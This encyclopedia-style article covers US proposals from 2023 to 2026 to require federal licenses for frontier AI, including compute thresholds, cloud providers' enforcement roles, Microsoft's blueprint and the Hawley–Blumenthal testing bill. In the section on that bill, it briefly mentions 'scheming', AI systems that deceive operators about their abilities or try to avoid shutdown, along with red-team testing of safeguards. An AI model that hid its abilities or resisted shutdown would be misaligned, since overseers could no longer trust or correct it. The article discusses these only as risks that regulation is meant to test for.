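# US proposals to make large-scale AI computing depend on a federal license, 2023–2026

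## How a federal license could be tied to computing power

A federal AI license requirement would make it illegal to build or release certain AI systems without permission from the US government. Between 2023 and 2026, members of Congress and advocacy groups proposed several versions of this rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some proposals identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them, and a few would also require firms that make or rent out computing hardware to help enforce the rule. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

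Licensing had some early support from industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advocated licenses for powerful frontier models in 2023. The second Trump administration then made deregulation its policy. Its June 2026 order on government access to models before release made participation voluntary for companies. In practice, Congress would have to create any binding license.

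### What a training run needs and who controls it

To train a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of specialized chips called AI accelerators, a data center that can power and cool them, and weeks or months of running time. Nvidia's H100 was the leading accelerator in early 2024. The chips have to work as one machine, which with the methods of 2024 meant putting them in one place (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). A machine of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud arm had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

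Very few firms design and make the most advanced AI chips. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips that outside customers ordered in 2020, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. These shares are now several years old, and they cover only who can make and sell a chip. After the sale, the data center's owner decides who may use it. Outside China, a few cloud providers, above all Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, held most of the data centers that could train a large model. Most developers rented computing power from them, by the second or by the month.

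Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Meta keeps most of its computing for itself. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. A law requiring suppliers to check their customers would require Google to check itself. Heim and colleagues see an unusually strong incentive for suppliers and developers to collude on false reports in such cases, since both profit from fast progress. They suggest treating a firm's internal use like a customer's, adding outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and perhaps licensing the suppliers too.

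### Counting the operations

A rule about large training runs needs a measure of size. The usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

Estimates of training compute count only a share of the chips' peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations.

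Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent of peak performance, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time and reach the threshold after about 57 days. Outside estimates can easily be off by that much. The share of peak performance is the uncertain figure in the calculation, and halving it doubles the time needed.

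A cloud provider can estimate a customer's computing use more easily than an outsider can, because its billing records already show which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. It multiplies the chips' peak performance by their number, the rental time and the share of peak performance they achieved. The provider can assume that share or measure it, using counters inside the chips or the power they draw. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit based on the same calculation, in which cloud providers would report each customer's total twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

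A customer's total computing use sets only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the same chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or served a finished model to users. A developer can also split a model's training between two suppliers and stay under the threshold at both. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that suppliers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers pool their information.

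### Registration, testing and two kinds of license

People use "licensing" loosely for rules that put very different burdens on developers. The lightest is registration, in which a developer tells the government what it is doing and may then go ahead. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes this approach to developers. It would require large developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill's licenses are for the outside bodies that would assess developers.

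Under mandatory testing, the developer must also hand its model over for examination before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, with the Department of Energy as examiner, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported at the time. A testing law can require an examination without requiring the model to pass, and it can leave open whether a bad result keeps the model off the market. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy secretary to send Congress a plan that includes recommendations on licensing within 360 days of enactment, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 2938*.

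Under a deployment license, a developer may train any model it likes but may not legally make it available for outside use until an agency approves the finished model, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a new drug. The developer bears the risk that the agency will refuse.

When a license is required to train a model, officials must decide before training starts, when there is no model to examine. They can review the developer's record, security and plans, and the amount of computing it intends to use, which is a proxy for how capable the model may be. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require companies to get authorization to develop qualifying advanced models and a separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

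If officials do nothing, a registered developer can proceed, but a developer applying for a license must wait. Some bills add an emergency power to registration so that the government can stop a model it judges dangerous. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted such a power in September 2026. Even with this power, a registered developer can proceed unless the government acts.

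Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to impose controls as early as the training run, before there is a model to test. First, a trained model is a file, and running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, so once someone has stolen or published the file, no regulator could find every place where it runs. Second, a model can do harm before any release, for example if its developer uses it internally with access to private code, or if it designs something dangerous that then circulates independently of the model. Neither reason shows that officials could predict which runs to refuse. Sastry and colleagues would reserve such controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, and they warn that some narrow models are dangerous despite using little computing.

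### What compute suppliers could have to do

A license binds the developer, and lawmakers can decide separately whether compute suppliers must help enforce it. These suppliers are the firms that make or sell AI chips, run data centers or rent out computing power. Heim and colleagues, who write about data-center and cloud firms but not chip makers, describe them as guardians of security, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A law could require suppliers to report, check their customers, refuse unlicensed customers, or shut down a computing run.

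Reporting is the lightest requirement, since suppliers already keep most of the records. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' locations, and required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Neither duty involved a license. The 60,000 H100s in the estimate above total 6 × 10^19 operations per second, at 10^15 each. The cluster threshold was high enough to exclude them, even though they could pass the order's separate threshold for training runs in two months.

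A customer check goes further by requiring the supplier to establish who the customer is, and sometimes what the computing is for. The approach is modeled on banking, where failures can lead to large fines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments could pause AI development, cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its checks. Heim and colleagues think that suppliers can verify identity if they are rigorous and concentrate on the largest customers. Purpose is harder to verify, but a supplier can make a good guess without reading the customer's code, because a big training run has a recognizable pattern: tens of thousands of chips in steady use, with heavy traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have built software that uses such signs to tell AI jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy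 across ten types of model. However, they generated most of the test jobs themselves on a few hardware setups, and nobody in the tests was trying to disguise a job. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The law would tie a license to computing power by barring suppliers from providing computing above a set scale until the customer shows its license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the aim as letting only verified and approved users reach the level that frontier training needs. Suppliers already block accounts routinely, for reasons such as unpaid bills, and Heim and colleagues rate this form of enforcement highly feasible. The government would still need to set a formal rule on who may have computing at what scale, and to give suppliers a way to check with the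 regulator whether a license is valid.

The same mechanism could shut down a run that has already started, though this would be much worse for the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest doing so when a run exceeds the amount of computing its approval allows, or when the developer is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted parties. In 2024 the government had no explicit power to order such a shutdown against a domestic developer. They want any new power to include an appeal process, which seems a minimum safeguard because a mistaken order might waste weeks of a very expensive run.

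Compute suppliers are better suited to policing a license to train than a license to deploy. They can cut off an account, but they cannot tell which model a customer is running without looking at its code or data, which cloud providers do only if the customer agrees, the law compels them or the system's health requires it. A license to deploy could still be enforced without suppliers, through penalties against the developer. A bill can also regulate suppliers without creating a license. California's S.B. 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required no license but, as CSIS notes, put obligations on compute providers as well as developers.

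### The case for going through suppliers, and its limits

Computing power is the easiest of AI's ingredients to police. Sastry and colleagues compare it with data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties, and it scores high on each. Large facilities are detectable because they use enormous amounts of power and need permits to do so. Chips are excludable because their holder can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. The amount of computing is quantifiable using the product above. The supply is concentrated in a few firms that new competitors cannot quickly join. Algorithms are harder to control because nobody can take them back after publication. The US government tried to restrict a new encryption method called RSA in the 1970s and failed.

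Heim and colleagues also argue that regulating through computing suppliers would limit paperwork. One supplier typically serves several AI developers and can tell from its bills which are large enough to matter, so a regulator could reach those developers through a few suppliers without involving everyone else. Airlines already check passengers' identities and banks already screen payments under similar arrangements, and there are far fewer suppliers of frontier-scale computing than banks.

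Several of these advantages could weaken. As algorithms improve, a given level of capability needs less computing each year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Training spread across many sites would make facilities harder to spot, and an owner can already hide one underground, though this costs more. A regulator can learn little about what runs inside a data center from its location. Strict rules in one country give customers a reason to go elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on other governments joining. A regulator that sees every large customer's usage also holds commercial secrets, and someone can abuse the power to ration computing.

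Both papers argue that the mechanisms they describe are feasible. Sastry and colleagues prescribe no policy and say they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable. Heim and colleagues call their scheme a concept that is not ready for use. No government had tried a license of this kind, so neither group could point to a working example.

### From a framework to a law

Proposals take several forms that look alike in headlines. A framework is a published statement of what a law should contain, without bill text. A model law is a complete text that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt. A discussion draft is a text that members of Congress circulate for comment. One example is Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on June 4, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress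 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its title page had a blank space where the bill number would go.

A proposal becomes a bill when a member introduces it and it receives a number, with H.R. for the House and S. for the Senate. Press accounts can still call a bill a draft after that, as Wilkins (2026) did in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* on November 11, when the superintelligence bill already had a House number. The bill then goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend it and send it to the full chamber, but most bills never leave committee. The House can pass a bill by simple majority, while the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate first. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto.

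A bill has to go through all of this within one Congress. Each Congress lasts two years and ends on January 3 of an odd-numbered year, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee. Unfinished bills from the 118th Congress lapsed on January 3, 2025. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027, so the bills from 2025 and 2026 in the table below have until then to become law. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Frameworks and model laws have no such deadline, because they were never before Congress.

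The table includes measures related to licensing, such as testing and shutdown bills. Steptoe gives the status of the bills it lists as of August 3, 2026. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the status of the superintelligence bill after the November elections.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsor | Form | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley | Framework | Published; no bill text |
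| April 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model law | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | Model law | Published; no vote in Congress |
| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Sens. Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Framework | Published; a bill followed in December 2024 |
| Dec. 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Sen. Romney and others | Introduced bill | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
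| Autumn 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced bill | Introduced; not law |
| 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced bill | Introduced (August 3) |
| June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft | Released for comment |
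| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced bill | Introduced (August 3) |
| Summer 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Introduced bill | Introduced (August 3) |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate bill with power to block models | Senate negotiators | Draft | Under negotiation (September 14) |
| Sept. 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | Introduced bill | In committee (November) |

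## Licenses for developers in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and the 2025 bill that followed

Two companies that would have needed a federal AI license were among the first to advocate one in Washington. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a licensing agency on May 16, 2023. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with computing power, published a more detailed scheme nine days later. That September, the subcommittee's chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, put licensing at the top of a framework. The bill they introduced in 2025 contained a mandatory testing program but no license.

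### Altman's licensing agency

According to The Washington Times (2023), Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for the development and release of models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules, he first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He told the senators that training compute would be the easiest way to decide who needed a license, though he would have preferred a test of what a model can do. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he was open to a global agency as well as an American one.

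Altman (2023) asked for less in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He proposed "licensing or registration requirements," which left room for registration alone, the lighter rule.

Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs," according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which argued that the licensing proposal was not ready. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus also wanted an agency, while Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. By May 2025 Altman was asking senators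 for regulation that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025).

### Microsoft's licensed models in licensed data centers

Altman had talked about licensing developers, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, extended the idea to data centers. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023) endorsed Altman's call and asked for a new regulator to run the licensing. Microsoft had its own interest in the details because it already operated the kind of data center it wanted the government to license. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI.

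The government would begin by deciding which models to cover. Smith wanted the scheme to apply only to a small number of models at or beyond the frontier. He proposed starting with a threshold for training compute, then switching "in short order" to a test of dangerous capabilities, because he thought better algorithms and new designs would make compute a less useful measure. He gave no number for the threshold.

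A developer of a covered model would then need a license to develop or deploy it. Smith suggested that the license require the developer to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, have its own staff and outside experts test it before release, pass several checkpoints along the way, and keep monitoring the model after release. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the assessed risk and on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining risk.

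The data center would need a separate license. Its operator would have to show that it met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the design of its safety systems, and perhaps that it complied with export controls. Smith compared this to the way governments license telecommunications networks. Developers would have to "know the cloud," meaning they could run their models only in licensed data centers. They could choose among several licensed vendors or get a license for their own facility, as a company like Google presumably would have done.

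A licensed operator would also take on continuing duties:

- It would protect the models it hosts from theft and attack, and exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator.
- For sensitive uses, it would check who is using the model. Smith left open whether the operator, the developer or the company selling the application should collect the customer's details.
- It might report any customer whose computing use looks like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate.
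- It would help to enforce export controls.

The report of large computing use would tie the license to computing power, because a regulator that received one could check whether the customer had a license to train. Smith also thought that operators with good customer checks could reassure regulators that all the necessary licenses were in place. He did not propose requiring operators to turn away unlicensed customers, and he gave chip makers no duties in the licensing scheme.

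Smith was inconsistent about which data centers would need a license. One passage covers those used for the "testing or deployment" of powerful models, while a chart covers those used for training and deployment. Leaving out training would have defeated much of the license's purpose because, as Smith notes elsewhere in the same document, running a finished model does not need the specialized infrastructure required to build one. The proposed reports on large training runs suggest that he meant to include it.

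He also proposed that AI systems controlling designated critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic, would have to run in licensed data centers, where the operator could halt the system if its software controls failed. A utility could get a license for its own facility.

### The academic case

In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. They argued that ordinary regulation, which punishes harm after it occurs, is a poor fit for frontier models for three reasons. A model's dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Dangerous abilities also spread quickly, because others can steal a model, copy its methods or download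 it if the developer has published it.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concluded that a government needs safety standards, registration and reporting so that it knows what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. For compliance, the paper mainly considered licenses and an agency that can investigate and fine. A license has the advantage of working before harm occurs, and the paper pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It discussed requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. It offered training compute above 10^26 operations as an example of a simple first test for which models to cover.

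The argument for licensing depends on the dangers being severe. For a model that can do only moderate damage, fines after the fact would cost less and would not make anyone wait. Anderljung and colleagues knew they were writing about abilities future models might have, and they warned that regulation could slow useful innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

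Sen. Blumenthal's office published the two senators' one-page framework as the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, gives the date as September 7, 2023. The first of the framework's five headings is licensing, and the others concern legal liability, national security, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

The licensing rule would apply to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and to companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Including the second group makes the framework much broader than Altman's or Microsoft's proposal. A facial recognition system can be small and take little computing to train, so a regulator looking at computing use would not notice it.

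The framework is less clear about what these companies would have to do. The heading refers to a licensing regime, but the first sentence under it would require companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. As conditions of the license, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting incidents that cause harm. These conditions go beyond registration. The senators also wrote of "companies seeking licenses," which suggests that the body could turn a company down. They did not give the grounds for refusal or say what a company without a license would be unable to do.

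The license conditions cover how a company operates, so the license seems to apply to the company rather than to each model. If so, a licensed developer could train one model after another without returning for approval, as long as it maintained its programs. Microsoft's proposal, which called for notice before each large training run and checkpoints during it, would have given a regulator more control over any single model.

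The oversight body could audit companies that apply for a license. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. It would report on technical developments and economic effects such as job losses, and run a public database of models and serious incidents. The senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to limit capture by industry and the movement of staff between the regulator and the companies. People harmed by AI could also sue the companies themselves. The senators wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

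The framework leaves at least four matters for a bill to settle. It has no threshold to separate a "sophisticated" model from an ordinary one. It does not specify when a company needs its license. The natural reading is a license to deploy, since testing must come before deployment, but the rule applies to companies "developing" models and could equally begin with training. The framework has no penalties for operating without a license. It also does not name the oversight body or specify whether Congress would create a new agency or use an existing one. The Center for AI Policy's model law filled many of these gaps the following April.

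The Blumenthal–Hawley framework places almost no requirements on compute suppliers. The word "hardware" appears once, in the national security section, where the senators call for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions on transfers of advanced models and equipment to China, Russia and other adversary nations, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. Those restrictions would apply to chip makers only as exporters. The framework does not mention data centers, cloud providers or computing power. A chip maker could sell to an unlicensed American developer, and a cloud provider could rent to one, without breaking any of its rules. Microsoft and Google would need licenses only because they also develop models.

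The senators adopted Microsoft's call for a licensing agency but dropped its proposal to license data centers. They kept its phrase "safety brakes" but changed the meaning. Smith used it to mean the ability to shut down an AI system that runs a power grid. In the framework, it includes telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them request a human review.

### What Microsoft and Nvidia told the senators

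The subcommittee held a hearing on September 12, 2023, five days after the date on the framework. Smith testified for Microsoft in support of the framework. He asked for licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency to oversee them.

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, was much more skeptical about control through hardware. He told the senators that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. He argued that American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but customers had alternatives, and anyone could send AI software across the world in moments. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licenses, which would have applied to the use of AI rather than to the companies that make the chips.

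Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying this, since a rule built around chips would affect it first. Its dominance of data-center GPU design is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no company controls a chokepoint. Dally's argument about the long run was stronger, because buyers who cannot get American chips have a reason to pay for worse ones, and those improve as more people buy them.

### The 2025 bill

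Hawley, whose party by then controlled the Senate, sponsored S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), and introduced it with Blumenthal on September 29, 2025. The bill is only a few pages long, but it specifies most of what the framework had left open.

The 2025 bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same number as in President Biden's executive order. The Energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Smith had wanted to replace the compute threshold quickly, but under this bill that would take nearly as much work as passing a new law.

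A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. Developers would have to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, give the department whatever the program needs, including the system's code, the training data, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the software that runs the model, and detailed information about the system's training and design. Developers normally guard the weights most closely, since anyone who has them can run the model.

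No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. Deployment means releasing, selling or giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and includes publishing an open-source model. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, interprets the developers' duties as starting on the day of enactment, and the bill sets no later date for them. Developers would therefore be required to take part in the program for up to 90 days before it was set up.

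The tests would include classified evaluations and attempts by expert teams to get around a model's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those real attackers might use. Outside assessors would also run tests where feasible. The department would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident," a term that covers weapons use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, serious damage to jobs, competition or civil liberties, and "scheming," in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or tries to avoid being shut down. The term also covers loss of control, which the senators defined to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, a definition that, read literally, covers many ordinary software bugs.

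After testing, the department gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill sets no passing grade, includes no approval decision, and attaches no consequences to the report. A developer that had cooperated could release its model the next day, even if the tests found that the model hides its abilities from its operators.

Press accounts made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office, more accurately described a duty to submit product information to the department before deployment.

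The department could still delay a release in practice. The bill does not define what it means to "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing the tests. A developer might not know whether it had complied until the department stopped making requests, and with a penalty of $1,000,000 a day, it would be unlikely to risk a release before then. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers, but calls the result "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The review also notes that the bill provides no new funding, and a short-staffed program would make long waits more likely.

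Supporters of stronger rules had the opposite worry. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill but objected that developers do not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally. The text is a little more ambiguous about training. The duty to hand over materials on request is not limited to models that are about to be released, and someone who starts a training run can count as a developer. But a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a run that has not yet reached that number may fall outside the bill. MIRI is plainly right about internal use, because a company could run a covered model on its own servers for years without triggering the ban on deployment.

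The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the first plan would draw on about nine months of testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to outline proposals for automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing use and cloud deployments, and suggest whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. Separately, the program would develop options for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no expiry date of its own, but it would have little effect without a program for developers to join.

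### What survived of the license

S. 2938 is far more precise than the framework, and it asks for less. The table compares it with the two proposals from 2023.

| | Microsoft's blueprint (May 2023) | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (Sept. 2023) | S. 2938 (Sept. 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with the most capable models | Those with advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Those with systems trained on more than 10^26 operations |
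| What a developer needs | A license to develop or deploy | A license from an independent body | Cooperation with Energy Department testing |
| Can officials refuse? | Yes | Apparently, on unstated grounds | No |
| Penalty | None given | None given | At least $1,000,000 a day |
| Data centers and cloud providers | Own license, customer checks, possible reports | No role | No role; the secretary must propose ways to monitor them |
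| Chip makers | No role | Export controls only | No role |

The framework's licensing section covered testing, information about models, oversight by an independent federal body and a range of company programs. The 2025 bill keeps the testing and information requirements but replaces the independent body with an existing cabinet department, whose secretary answers to the president. It makes licensing a topic for a report to Congress rather than a requirement. The report also covers compute suppliers, whom the framework had left out of licensing.

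The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter showed no further action as of June 2026. Hawley does not sit on that committee, and only one of its 28 members had signed on. PolicyRisk lists two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who joined on March 19, 2026.

Blackburn also put the text into a much larger bill of her own. Its long title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance*, and her office calls it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The 2026 draft, which has no bill number, contains 17 titles on subjects including chatbots for children, copyright and political bias. Title VI repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, with the same threshold, fines, recommendations on licensing and seven-year limit.

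An earlier version of Sen. Blackburn's bill would have required large developers of frontier models to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, in exchange for preemption of state laws on the same subject, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It would also have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Neither provision appears in the later draft's table of contents, but the Energy Department program does. None of the chip or data-center provisions in either version depends on whether a customer is licensed.

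### The argument over licenses and incumbents

Critics objected from the start that a license would protect the companies asking for it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared AI executives who wanted regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, and said they wanted a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by startups and open-source software. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, so he also had a financial interest in the outcome.

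Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that restricting who may build powerful models concentrates power in a few developers, and that governments should instead regulate how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, also opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that training gets cheaper every year, so determined developers would find a way around the license. They also argued that everyone else would build on a handful of approved models, and a flaw in one of them would spread to thousands of products.

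Applying for a license costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, and a newcomer pays before it has any revenue. Established companies are also likely to help write the conditions, because they have the expertise. Smith's blueprint, for example, commits Microsoft to sharing its "specialized knowledge" to help governments set the threshold and to helping define what a licensee must do. His data-center license would have added to the advantage of established companies, since a developer without its own facility would have to rent from a licensed operator, and Microsoft was one of the largest operators.

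Supporters of licensing answered that it would apply only above a threshold. Altman told the senators that new rules should not slow down startups, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. Smith insisted that only a few models would need a license and that an operator would not have to be a giant like Microsoft to qualify. A threshold would spare the great majority of startups, which build on other companies' models or train small ones, but it would not help a startup that wants to compete at the frontier.

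How much a licensing requirement would hurt a startup depends on the compute threshold. A run of 10^26 operations takes about two months on 60,000 H100 chips, by Heim and colleagues' estimate, and a company that can pay for that can also pay for lawyers and tests. A long wait or an unexplained refusal would hurt it more than the expense, which is a reason to want deadlines and an appeal in any licensing law. The objection that licensing hurts startups is much stronger against the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which has no threshold and would require a license from a small company selling facial recognition.

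Not all the established companies wanted a license. Montgomery of IBM argued against regulating the technology itself, and a Google white paper, which Smith cites with approval, recommended that existing regulators update their own rules to cover AI. OpenAI stopped asking for a license, which is weak evidence that licenses are not clearly good for incumbents. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have concluded that it would do better under no federal rules at all, and a company that prefers no regulation to licensing can still benefit from licensing if it is enacted.

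The critics' strongest argument concerns open models. Under Microsoft's scheme, a covered model could run only in licensed data centers, and its developer would have to monitor it after release. Nobody can meet either requirement for a model that the public can download and run anywhere, so the scheme would in effect have ended open release at the frontier. That would have removed one of the main sources of competition for companies that sell access to closed models. Whether that loss would be justified depends on how dangerous the models are, since no one can recall a harmful model after its open release.

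S. 2938 avoids most of this problem, because a developer that has cooperated with the tests may publish its weights. A newcomer would face the burden of testing but could not be refused. The fines still favor large companies, because the minimum is $1,000,000 a day for everyone and a company of Google's size could pay that for years.

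## Training permits and chip records in the Center for AI Policy's model law

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete licensing bill for Congress to consider, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill specified when a company would need a license and what would happen if it went without one, both of which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 had left open. The developer of a highly capable system would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment, and anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit could go to prison. The government would also track advanced AI chips.

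From the start, the center wanted the government to have strong powers. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* said that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and would need to have secured computing resources and be prepared to shut projects down. In the press release for the bill, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued more mildly that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully, so the government must monitor frontier models and be ready to step in during an emergency.

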